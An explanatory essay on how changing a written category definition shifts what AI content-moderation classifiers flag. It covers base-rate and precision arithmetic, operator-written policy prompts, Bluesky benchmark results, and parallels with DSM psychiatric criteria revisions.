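# How changing a definition changes what an AI system flags

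## From a written definition to a flag

Many organisations use AI systems to sort large numbers of items into categories. Social networks use them to find hate speech in posts, banks use them to find fraud in payments, and security agencies may use them to find extremism in messages. When a system labels an item as belonging to the category, that label is called a *flag*. A flag can lead a network to remove a post, a bank to stop a payment, or an analyst to open a file on someone.

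Someone has to write down what counts as belonging to a category like this, and that written rule is the *definition*. It can be in a published policy, a labelling guide for human reviewers, or the instructions given to a language model. The *operator* is the company, agency or person that deploys the system and sets its instructions, and the operator can usually rewrite the definition at will. Rewriting it changes the number of flags and the number of wrong flags, even though the category's name, the model and the dashboard's charts stay the same. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) tested language models as annotators and found that swapping one definition of a concept for a competing one changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model.

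Who should control these definitions, and under what rules, depends partly on how a definition becomes a flag and partly on arithmetic that doctors know from screening tests.

### The chain

A flag starts with a vague concept. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a scheme from the social sciences that moves from the concept to an explicit definition, then to the instruments that apply it (classifiers, labelling guides, scoring rules), and finally to the measurements. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. Whoever writes the definition has to pick the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then the patterns that someone can count, such as comparing a group to animals. A colleague reading the list might notice that it leaves out slurs. Each of these choices includes or excludes items before any model runs, and on a large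 platform policy staff usually make them.

The next step is to get the definition into the model, and the older method is to train it on labelled data. People apply the definition to thousands of examples, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match their labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier never receives the policy itself and can only infer it from the examples, so changing the policy requires retraining.

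In the newer approach, the operator writes the definition into the prompt, and a language model receives it with each item. The gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way. In one of OpenAI's examples, a video game forum could give them its own rule about posts that discuss cheating.

The training route involves many people. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the music service Spotify, describes policy experts who write guidelines, annotators who label by them and sometimes disagree, and machine-learning staff who train the model and set its thresholds. When the guidelines change, relabelling the old examples is often impractical, so a retrained model can end up learning from two definitions at once. The process is slow and messy, but its slowness means that nobody changes a definition without several colleagues knowing.

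*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) points out that editing one sentence of a prompt is enough to reconfigure the moderation. Palla and colleagues warn that such edits are hard to track afterwards, and that even turning paragraphs into bullet points can shift a model's outputs. The operator's control is also limited because text in earlier layers of the prompt takes priority over the moderation rules, so whoever writes those layers can also influence the moderation.

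The model normally produces a score. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this formally. The model receives a task instruction, a policy and a piece of content as one input, and estimates the probability that the content violates the policy. The system then compares that probability with a threshold. The content comes from outside the system, but people chose the instruction, the policy and the threshold.

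A public example is OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to a free service that scores text and images from 0 to 1 in thirteen categories. Its description of "hate" covers hatred based on race, religion, disability and several other traits, and adds that hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, is harassment. That sentence moves insults against those other groups from the hate count to the harassment count. In the guide's sample output, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags it only for violence. An operator who set a cutoff of 0.3 on the raw scores would have flagged it for both. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and tells developers that rules built on the scores may need recalibration, because an upgrade can change the flags even if the definition and the cutoff stay the same.

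With so many people involved, an organisation may not have a single definition. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, write that at Cisco, the network equipment company, a category like harassment starts out with a two-paragraph public description, a detailed workbook that the human review team maintains, and a prompt in the code. The three contradict each other on, for example, whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. Someone can change the workbook without updating the prompt, or change either without updating the public description, which is the only one outsiders can read. Berlin and Swanda say that small differences in definition change flag rates by an order of magnitude.

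### The arithmetic of flags

Four quantities are enough to see what a change of definition does.

The *base rate*, written p, is the share of all items that meet the current definition. *Sensitivity*, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of those items that the system flags. *Specificity* is the share of items that don't meet the definition that the system leaves unflagged. *Precision*, which medical researchers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that meet the definition.

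Flags come from two places. Among the items that meet the definition, a share p of the total, the system catches a fraction equal to its sensitivity. Among the others, a share 1 − p, it wrongly flags a fraction equal to 1 − specificity. Adding them gives:

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

precision = p × sensitivity ÷ flagged share

The formula for precision is Bayes' theorem applied to a test. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the same formula for disease screening.

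Suppose a hate speech classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% screens 1,000,000 messages. Under the original definition, 1% of the messages, or 10,000, are hate speech, and the classifier catches 9,000 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 990,000 messages, or 9,900. Of the 18,900 flags in total, a little under half are correct. The table adds a narrower and a wider definition of hate speech, with the same messages and error rates.

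| Definition | Base rate | Messages that meet it | Right flags | Wrong flags | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.2% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 9,980 | 11,780 | 15% |
| Original | 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 | 48% |
| Wide | 5% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 9,500 | 54,500 | 83% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes. With these error rates, the flagged share is 1% plus 0.89 times the base rate, so the system would produce 10,000 flags even if no message met the definition. Narrowing the category by four fifths therefore cuts the flags by only 38%, while precision falls to 15%. A manager who looked only at precision might wrongly conclude that the model had broken.

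Widening the definition creates the opposite and more worrying illusion, because precision rises from 48% to 83% and the system appears to have improved. Suppose the wider category contains the old one. The system still catches 9,000 of the 10,000 messages that met the old definition, but they are now among 54,500 flags. Another 36,000 flags meet only the added part of the new definition, and 9,500 meet neither part. For someone who still cares about the original category, only about 17% of the flags are now relevant, down from nearly half. Precision rises anyway because it is always measured against the current definition, so it cannot show whether changing the definition was a good idea.

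Real base rates are often lower than those in the table. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contained indicators of suicidal thinking or intent, and that 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At a base rate of 0.05%, a million messages would include 500 relevant ones. The imaginary classifier would find 450 of them and wrongly flag 9,995 others, for a precision of 4%. OpenAI makes the same point about rare diseases, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones if one person in 10,000 is ill.

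Measured figures for ordinary moderation look better than that, but they aren't reassuring. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7% of them unsafe by the platform's own categories. Four recent models with the full policy in their prompts had a precision between 0.31 and 0.55 and found 58% to 67% of the unsafe posts. The best of them, Gemini 3.5, must have had a specificity of about 98.5%, so the 99% in the example is realistic. All these rates are rough because the sample held only 27 unsafe posts. When the same four models judged posts that Bluesky had already labelled, 83.7% of which were unsafe, their precision rose to 0.87 or 0.88.

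### Error rates that do not stay fixed

On those already labelled posts, the share of unsafe posts that the models found also rose, to between 96% and 98%. The worked example is a simplification because it keeps sensitivity and specificity the same whatever the definition.

Sensitivity and specificity are commonly treated as fixed. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating both as inherently stable for practical purposes, and mentions only in passing that they can vary with prevalence. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, think that doctors and policymakers overlook the variation too often. They explain that it depends on how many people are near the cutoff. Diabetes, for instance, is defined as starting at a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L. A blood test with some measurement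 error will rarely misclassify a person whose true value is 12, but will often misclassify one whose true value is 6.9. In their simulations with 20% of the population ill, a test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when glucose values formed a single hump across the cutoff, compared with 98% and 99% when the ill and the healthy formed two separate humps.

The same pattern appears in text classification. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave thirteen language models and three human coders the same instructions for classification tasks from fourteen political science studies. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided the humans, and clarifying a vague instruction raised agreement among both people and capable models. Some items are hard for any person or model to classify because they lie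 near the boundary.

A new definition moves the boundary, perhaps to where many messages are ambiguous, and that could change the error rates. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of medical tests in which specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point of added prevalence. Hate speech can't be expected to follow the same numbers, but they give a sense of scale. If specificity fell at that rate over the four points between the original and the wide definition, it would drop from 99% to between 98.6% and 97%. The wide definition would then produce between 58,300 and 73,500 flags, with a precision of 77% down to 61%, and the share of flags that meet the old definition would shrink to between 15% and 12%. So if a broader category is also more ambiguous, assuming fixed error rates understates the errors that widening it would add. A careful rewrite can also make a category both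 broader and clearer.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

A rule might define hate speech as any post that contains a slur. If the system flags a gardening post that contains no slur, the classifier has misapplied the rule, and theResult is a *false positive under the definition*. The system might also flag a post in which a woman repeats a slur that a stranger shouted at her on a bus. Here the classifier applied the rule correctly, but hardly anyone would say the category was meant to include her post. This is a *false positive by the purpose*, caused by a fault in the rule.

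Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, make the corresponding distinction for economists who measure things with AI. Observational validity is whether a procedure carries out a definition faithfully, and construct validity is whether the definition captures the concept that the research question needs. A validation sample, meaning a random set of items that people label carefully by the written rule, can reveal errors of observation. It can't reveal flaws in the rule itself, because the people labeling the items follow the same rule.

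*Reporting incidence from a surveillance system with an operational case definition* (Kegler, 2005) describes how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted brain injuries by scanning electronic hospital and death records for certain diagnosis codes. A computer can easily find a code in a record, so the scan made practically no mistakes in applying its rule. But when reviewers in some states read the medical files, only about nine in ten of the cases met the clinical definition of a brain injury. The count was therefore about 11% too high (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11), and software that found the codes more accurately would not have corrected it.

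A change of definition can turn one kind of false positive into the other. The wide definition covers 36,000 messages that the original does not. Flagging one of these messages was an error under the original definition and lowered the reported precision, but it counts as correct under the wide one. If the message is still not what people mean by hate speech, the flag is still a mistake, but the statistics no longer count it. An operator can therefore reduce a high reported error rate, even without intending to, by widening the definition to include messages the system wrongly flagged.

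### What makes a change silent

A change of definition is *silent* when the category's name and the reported measures still look the same, and nobody tells the people it affects or the readers of the figures. Outsiders can easily mistake a silent change for a change in the messages themselves. If flags jump from 18,900 to 54,500, the operator may have widened the definition, or hateful messages, as originally defined, may have become five times as common. Both raise p from 1% to 5%, so the formulas give identical results.

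YouTube provides a real example, though with human moderators instead of a model. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, draws on internal training material from December 2024. Until then, a video "in the public interest" had to come down if a quarter of its content broke the rules. The new material raised the limit to half, and YouTube didn't announce the change publicly. In the first three months of 2025, the company removed 192,586 videos for hateful and abusive content, 22% more than a year earlier. More uploads or better detection could explain the increase, and the total doesn't show how many videos the new exemption saved. Someone who saw only that figure would guess that YouTube had become stricter or its users nastier. A spokesperson, Nicole Bell, told the newspaper that the definition of public interest is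 always evolving and that YouTube updates its guidance to match. She may well be sincere, since many silent changes probably feel like routine maintenance to the people who make them.

OpenAI did better with its mental health estimates. It warned that they might change significantly as it refined its categories, and that later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones. Readers know to be careful, but they can't tell from the warning how much of any future rise comes from changes to the definitions.

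There are three main views on who should control definitions. The first is that operators should, because they know their own users and risks and can fix a bad rule the day they discover it. The second is that it is better to leave established definitions alone. People who hold this view cite the long disputes over the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, where a few changed words can decide who counts as ill. The third is that a definition can change if the change is made openly and the operator *counts both ways*, applying the old and new definitions to the same items. In the example above, the dashboard would then have shown the 17% next to the 83%.

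Much of the disagreement is about facts. If models apply their own idea of hate speech regardless of the prompt, operators have less control than they think, and publishing the prompt explains less than it seems to. If a wider definition catches real cases that the old one missed, freezing the definition also does harm. It also matters whether people who gain or lose by the number of cases in a category tend to move its boundaries in their own favour, since operators are often among them. If outsiders could detect a changed definition from the published figures alone, there would be little need to force anyone to announce it.

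## The case for letting operators write their own definitions

The same word can be an insult in one community and a term of affection in another, so a single definition of hate speech will get some posts wrong. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested moderation systems on 300 social media posts containing slurs that the targeted groups have partly reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant group labelled each post, and by majority vote about 59% of the posts used the slur in its reclaimed sense. WildGuard, a safety model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged all of those as harmful. AllenAI built it to screen conversations with chatbots, so the test was a little unfair. But a platform using WildGuard couldn't fix the error, because the model doesn't take a policy that the platform could edit.

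Google's ShieldGemma model accepts a written policy. When Chance and Chang added a line to its hate speech policy allowing reclaimed slurs, the average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses. It also fell by 0.06 for abusive uses, making real abuse more likely to get through. Someone who knows the community is in a much better position to judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile than the developer of a model that many communities use.

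Definitions also go out of date. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes moderation at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, where the standards for acceptable content change often. The researchers collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women and sorted them into four levels of risk. After one policy change, 10,000 of the posts belonged at a different level. The share in ordinary traffic is probably lower, since the collection was built to study such changes. Still, an operator that has to retrain a classifier after each change will spend much of the year enforcing outdated rules.

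A fixed list of categories is also somebody's definition. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that Meta's safety model, Llama Guard, first followed six categories that Meta had drawn up, and later a list of 13 hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons. Bluesky relies on a vendor, Hive, for much of its image moderation. Majumdar and colleagues explain that Hive's software returns scores for 128 classes of content, and that Bluesky's code turns some of them into labels at fixed cutoffs, such as 0.96 for self-harm. According to Hive's notes, that class includes pictures of religious self-flagellation. A network for people who practise or study it might well define self-harm differently. Since someone has to write the definition, it seems odd to prefer a vendor that doesn't know the users.

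### Supplying the policy as a prompt

Until recently, the case for letting operators write their own definitions applied mostly to large companies, since only they could afford to train a classifier on their own rules. Palla and colleagues argued in early 2025 that language models had changed this, because an operator could respond to a new risk by rewriting the prompt, without a labelled dataset.

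In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, two models that classify content under a policy the developer writes. Anyone can download and modify them. Each model returns a decision along with its written reasoning about the policy. If the reasoning shows that the model misapplied a rule, the developer can reword the rule and run the same content again. The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks. OpenAI recommends the method for new or changing harms, for subtle subjects, and for cases where a developer has too few examples to train a classifier.

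OpenAI also says that it edits its own definitions, often launching a model with stricter policies and adjusting them as it learns what the risks are in practice. That seems sensible, but it also means that flags could fall in the weeks after a launch even if users' behavior didn't change.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the scores. In the hardest test, the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The general model that the larger one derives from scored 32.5%, the much bigger gpt-5-thinking 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%.

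On two public datasets OpenAI used the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, or sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either of its two components is low, so a system can't do well by flagging everything or almost nothing. The larger model scored 0.829 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and 0.793 on ToxicChat, a set of questions people asked an open-source chatbot.

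OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than the new models, and that the new models are slow and expensive to run on everything a platform carries. To limit that expense and delay, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth examining and sends only that to Safety Reasoner.

An outside test found a more serious weakness. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, wrote 3,000 policies for 1,000 conversations and asked models to name exactly which rules each conversation broke. When the rules were independent of one another, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got the whole set right in 38.6% of cases. It scored 2.0% when some rules made exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, and 0.2% when the policy also used an invented vocabulary. GPT-5.5, a newer general model, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%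 in the same three settings. Exact matching is a harsh standard, because a typical conversation broke five or six rules. Still, local definitions tend to be full of exceptions, such as "No slurs, unless the speaker is reclaiming one."

The remedy may be fairly simple. When Zhang and colleagues gave the safeguard model one rule at a time, with the relevant context already gathered, its score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. Better training may help too. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to interpret whatever policy it receives instead of memorising one. They report that it equals or beats frontier models across seven areas of harm while running on a single consumer graphics card, and they say that people can build a classifier this way by writing a policy.

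Definitions are hard to write, though. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams struggle to turn a safety goal into precise rules, which can leave gaps in protection or produce filters that catch far too much. It introduced six ready-made policies on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. OpenAI wrote them with advice from outside groups, including Common Sense Media. It calls them a starting point and tells developers to adapt them, because developers know the risks of their own products best.

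Templates like these save work, but many operators will presumably use them unchanged. Palla and colleagues similarly worry that if language models handle simple rules better than subtle ones, platforms may all drift towards the same simple rules, much as local American television stations once converged under a shared broadcasting code. Definitions would then vary very little between platforms, even though each could write its own.

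### A test on Bluesky

The best evidence for operator-written policies is ModerationBench, a collection of 4,000 Bluesky posts that Majumdar and colleagues published in September 2026. It has four sets of 1,000: random posts, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resemble labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and government agencies. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's published label definitions, and a third settled most of the disagreements. They judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, along with 83.7% of the labelled posts, 34.6% of the lookalikes, and none of the posts from verified organisations. So Bluesky had missed many violations that closely resembled ones it had caught.

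The researchers then gave models four versions of the policy. The shortest, at 242 words, had only the names of the labels and brief descriptions. Another added the reasons behind the rules, taken from Bluesky's community guidelines. A third replaced the reasons with detailed rules on what each label covers and exempts. The last combined all of this in about 3,000 words. Under the detailed rules, for instance, an insult aimed at a person can be "rude", but swearing at a situation is not.

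Detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Yet two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, made the same decision on 95% and 96% of the random posts, respectively, whichever version they received. Unsafe posts are so rare that changing the decision on a few posts in a hundred can halve the number of flags.

With the full policy, the four models that the researchers examined most closely scored as follows on the random posts.

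| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's deployed system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Every model scored much higher than Bluesky's system on F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight. An operator may weight them differently. In this sample, Bluesky's system missed 88% of the unsafe posts but never flagged a harmless one. A platform that is more concerned about wrongful removals than about rude posts might keep it.

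The precision column also shows that even a good definition can produce many false flags when few posts are unsafe. In a million random posts with the same 2.7% share of unsafe ones, Gemini 3.5 would flag about 33,000, nearly 15,000 of them harmless. GPT-5.6 would flag about 50,000, about 35,000 of them harmless. With the same policy text, the four models had a precision between 0.72 and 0.80 on the lookalike posts, about a third of which were unsafe. For 90% of its flags on random posts to be right, with recall unchanged, Gemini 3.5 could wrongly flag only about 2 in every 1,000 harmless posts, compared with about 15 now. Better wording might close some of that gap, but even an excellent rule can send thousands of harmless posts to an operator's reviewers.

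Specialised safety models did worse than general ones. Llama Guard, using the categories Meta trained it on, scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts and flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations. Llama 4, its base model, scored an F1 of 0.44 on the random posts with Bluesky's policy. When the researchers replaced Llama Guard's categories with that policy, its F1 rose only to 0.24, and it still missed insults and gory images that the policy explicitly describes. An operator who rewrote the definition for this model would get only part of the change they asked for. Shieldstral, a safety model designed to accept custom policies, flagged 34% of the random posts and scored an F1 of 0.13. It is far smaller than the general model the researchers compared it with, which may partly explain its poor results.

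This evidence supports detailed policies more clearly than local ones. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers took most of the detail from Hive's documentation and had a language model, Claude Sonnet, turn it into policy text. Much of the detail that helped therefore came from a vendor. The people who labelled the posts were researchers, not professional moderators, and the researchers didn't test what happens when a platform changes its policy. Other experiments have tested that directly by swapping one definition for another.

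The full policy also left much open to interpretation. One post said of a government, "Kill it with fire!" Gemma 4 classed it as safe political hyperbole and Qwen 3.5 classed it as a threat, and each quoted a passage of the policy in support. When two of the researchers reviewed such cases, they often disagreed about which decision was better.

An operator who can't easily put a rule into words can provide past decisions instead. With typical examples of each label, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59, almost the same as with the written policy. However, using examples made the cost 2.7 times higher for Gemini 3.5 and 32 times higher for GPT-5.6.

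### The self-serving edit

An operator who can change a rule in an afternoon can weaken a good rule as easily as fix a bad one. Suppose a network has promised its advertisers that hate speech will fall by half. It could add an exemption for "heated political debate" to the prompt, and the number of posts flagged as hate speech would drop by the next morning. Under the older method, several colleagues would have known about the change, and one of them might have asked the reason for it.

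An edit can change what a system flags without changing the rule itself. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini several versions of one policy and had it classify 2,115 requests for music playlists. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version had almost identical average accuracy, 78.90% and 78.97%, but led the model to classify some requests differently. An operator could try a dozen such versions with the same measured accuracy and keep the one whose mistakes don't affect its biggest customers.

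Secrecy makes this easier, and operators can have good reasons for it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* notes that some moderators may want to hide their prompts so that users can't work around them. But it argues that people subject to the rules need disclosure and a way to appeal, and that language models should only assist human decisions.

Defenders of operator control can reply that people can at least read a written policy. A trained classifier's definition is spread over thousands of labels and millions of numerical weights, which nobody can search for a suspicious exemption. Chance and Chang found that the two systems they could not steer, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, were also the ones whose criteria were hardest to see. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to the prompt and the reason for it, which outside reviewers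 could examine. They fear that documenting every small edit would be a burden, but ordinary version-control software records edits automatically, so most of the work would be explaining them.

Xiaohongshu's researchers based the decision on a library of past cases instead of a prompt, partly because a language model can judge the same post differently on two occasions. Their system finds the cases most similar to a new post and decides by a vote among their labels. To change the definition, the operator relabels cases or adds new ones. A reviewer can trace a flag to particular cases and the reasons stored with them.

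The strength of the reply depends on who can read the text. OpenAI's *gpt oss safeguard 120b*, the page for the larger model, describes the raw reasoning as meant for developers and safety practitioners, not general users. Someone whose post has been removed will see the policy and the reasoning only if the operator shares them. AI developers place some limits on what operators may do with their models, but operators can still keep their prompts private.

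The model's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. OpenAI warns that it may contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was applying. In Chance and Chang's tests, models that received definitions of reclaimed and abusive usage began to justify their decisions in the words of those definitions, but the decisions changed much less. An explanation that quotes the rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule determined the decision. An auditor would need the policy, its earlier versions and a sample of actual decisions, but operators can easily fail to keep the earlier versions. Once someone has overwritten the old prompt, outsiders may have less to inspect than under the older method, which left a set of labelled examples.

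## The case for leaving definitions alone, from the DSM debates

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) gives the criteria that a patient must meet for each disorder that the American Psychiatric Association (APA) recognises. It does much the same job as the policy in a moderation prompt, since clinicians use its short written rules to sort millions of people into categories. In the United States, a diagnosis can decide whether an insurer pays for treatment. It can also entitle a child to special education (Volkmar and McPartland, 2014, *From Kanner to DSM-5*) and help a state keep someone confined after a prison sentence ends.

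DSM-III appeared in 1980 and its revision, DSM-III-R, in 1987. DSM-IV followed in 1994, a revision of its text (DSM-IV-TR) in 2000, and DSM-5 in 2013. Many disorders kept their names while the criteria for diagnosing them changed, so psychiatrists have been arguing for decades about a problem that operators of AI systems are only now encountering.

### Stability as the default

Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who led the work on DSM-IV, argued for stability in *A Warning Sign on the Road to DSM-V* (Psychiatric Times, 2009), while the next edition was being prepared. His team had kept definitions by default, and anyone who wanted to change one had to bring strong evidence and show that the benefits outweighed the risks. Frances conceded that readers may suspect him of protecting his own work.

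The argument starts from how little anyone knows about the causes of mental illness. In 2009 psychiatry didn't have a single biological test ready for the criteria, so all the definitions described symptoms. Frances thought that rewriting them could bring only modest gains until research explained the disorders. But the disruption was certain. Clinicians would have to learn the new rules, and researchers would need new questionnaires and could no longer compare their results with older ones. Volkmar and McPartland describe a severe case of this problem in autism research. Researchers had no consistent definition of autism before 1980, and much of their early work is now difficult or impossible to interpret.

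Some of these problems are much smaller for an AI system, because a language model doesn't need months of training to follow a new prompt. But the loss of comparability is the same. A chart of hate speech flags that spans a change of prompt mixes counts made under two definitions, as does a series of autism studies that spans two editions of the DSM.

The DSM-IV team tested proposals in three stages: a review of the published research, a new analysis of existing data, and field trials, in which clinicians tried draft criteria on patients in varied settings. It consulted more than 1,000 advisers and looked especially for people who opposed the changes. In 1991 it published an *Options Book* with the alternative criteria for every disorder, so that outsiders could object before the decisions were final. Four volumes explaining the decisions came out afterwards.

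In the field trial for autism, more than 100 clinicians at over 20 sites rated nearly 1,000 cases on both the old criteria and the proposed ones. They found that the 1987 definition was too broad, with a false positive rate of about 60% among people with significant intellectual disability.

Even so, a change got past the safeguards. Rosen, Lord and Volkmar (2021) mention in *The Diagnosis of Autism* that during final production someone edited the criteria for Asperger's disorder, an autism-related diagnosis, beyond what the committee had decided. Testing and consultation are worth less if the wording can still change afterward. An operator runs the same risk by reviewing a policy carefully and then letting an engineer shorten it for the prompt.

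Frances accused the DSM-5 leaders of abandoning most of this procedure. They required working group members to sign confidentiality agreements and planned no options book, and the chairman, David Kupfer, had told a newspaper that there were "no constraints on the degree of change". Frances was most alarmed by proposals to add milder or earlier forms of existing disorders, such as minor depression. Many more people are near the boundary of a disorder than well inside it, so he expected tens of millions of new false positives. Most of the experts worked in university clinics, where they saw highly selected patients. In his experience, such experts worry a great deal about missed cases but rarely about false positives.

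### Two words in a criterion

Frances's best evidence is a mistake of his own concerning the paraphilias, a group of disorders that includes voyeurism and pedophilia. In *Issues for DSM-V*, First and Frances (2008) call it the only outright mistake in DSM-IV-TR.

DSM-III-R had two main criteria for these disorders. Criterion A required recurrent sexual urges and fantasies of a particular kind. Criterion B required that the person had acted on the urges or felt distress about them. An act therefore counted toward a diagnosis only if the person also had the urges.

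The DSM-IV team wanted to remind clinicians that symptoms alone don't make a mental disorder. It added a sentence requiring "clinically significant distress or impairment" to most definitions in the manual, and in the paraphilias this sentence replaced criterion B. The team also added "or behaviors" to the fantasies and urges in criterion A, because behavior usually brings people with paraphilias to a clinician. Frances says the team made this change only for technical reasons.

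Some conservative religious groups soon took the new criterion B to mean that pedophilia no longer counted as a disorder unless it distressed the person who had it. DSM-IV-TR resolved this by restoring the old criterion B for paraphilias with nonconsenting victims, but it left "or behaviors" in criterion A.

Those two words did more harm in the civil commitment of sex offenders. From 1990 onwards, American states passed laws that let them confine some sex offenders indefinitely after their prison terms. *Inventing Diagnosis for Civil Commitment of Rapists* (Zander, 2008) reports that twenty states and the federal government had such laws by 2008. The Supreme Court upheld them, but the state has to show that the offender has a mental disorder that distinguishes him from an ordinary repeat criminal. The laws use their own term, "mental abnormality", and courts look to the DSM for help in applying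 it.

Some of the expert witnesses in these cases took the "or" literally. They treated behavior alone as enough for criterion A, so a man who had committed several rapes had a paraphilia simply because he had committed them. This gave the state the disorder it needed. First and Frances write that this reading blurs the distinction between mental disorder and ordinary crime, and that they never intended it. In terms of AI flags, these diagnoses were arguably correct under the definition but false positives given its purpose.

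It is hard to tell how much of the damage the wording caused. First and Frances say that evaluators "sometimes" used it this way, but give no count. Zander's history puts more weight on demand for a diagnosis. In Washington state, 42.6% of the men held under the law had the diagnosis "paraphilia not otherwise specified", a catch-all for less common conditions. Zander attributes its popularity for rapists to a 2002 handbook by Dennis Doren, a psychologist at a Wisconsin state hospital. Doren asked for evidence that the offender was aroused by the lack of consent, so his version didn't rest on acts alone. It was nearly identical to a diagnosis that the APA's trustees had rejected ten to four in 1986. DeClue later proposed a version that did include "or behaviors", and Zander observes that any rapist who reoffended over at least six months would meet it.

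This history supports Frances's warning about small edits, but it also shows a limit of his remedy. The state laws gave psychiatric diagnoses a new use, and evaluators used the leftover category to revive a definition the APA had rejected. Neither step required changing the manual. A definition can stay the same for years and still become dangerous when someone attaches a heavier penalty to it. A platform would do this if it began suspending accounts over a flag that previously only moved a post lower in the feed.

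First and Frances recommended another edit to take the two words out again. There was a precedent in the same manual. *Autism Spectrum Disorder Versus Autism Spectrum Disorders* notes that DSM-IV-TR had already corrected the text on PDD-NOS ("pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified"), the diagnosis for people who had some features of autism but didn't meet the full criteria for it. So even people who strongly prefer stable definitions need some way to fix errors between editions.

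### What the field trials failed to predict

Frances is confident in testing, but he admits in Psychiatric Times that even careful field testing can't fully predict how people will use a definition. Diagnoses of autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and bipolar disorder rose suddenly after DSM-IV, and he thinks the new definitions may be part of the reason, along with many other factors. Yet field trials for two of the three had predicted no substantial difference in rates.

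A likely explanation is that a field trial varies the criteria while keeping the patients and clinicians fixed. The autism trial included only cases in which a clinician already thought autism was possible. It could compare definitions on those cases, but it couldn't show how many more parents would ask for an assessment once the diagnosis became better known, or how a busy family doctor would read the criteria. Frances also expected drug companies to search any new edition for changes that could increase sales and then sponsor "education" about them, which no trial of draft criteria would detect.

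Frances takes the failure as a reason to change less. But if the best tests available can't show that a change is safe, hardly any proposal could meet his burden of proof, and his default of leaving definitions alone would become a ban on changing them. It seems more reasonable to keep testing, and to keep measuring after the new definition is in use. Operators have an easier job than psychiatrists, since they can run a new prompt on last month's messages in an afternoon. But they still can't test it on the messages people will write after learning the new rule.

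### What stability preserves

The DSM-5 leadership answered that an unchanged definition also keeps its errors, which leave people without help. The *bereavement exclusion* was their most disputed example. A clinician can normally diagnose major depression after two weeks of symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest. DSM-IV made an exception for people who had lost a loved one within the past two months, unless their symptoms were especially severe, for instance if they were suicidal.

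DSM-5 dropped the exception. The APA argued that the two-month limit was misleading because grief commonly lasts a year or two. It also argued that a death can trigger a true depression in a vulnerable person, and that this depression responds to the same treatments as any other. Under the old rule, a man whose wife had left him could receive a diagnosis after two weeks, while a widower with the same symptoms might have to wait two months.

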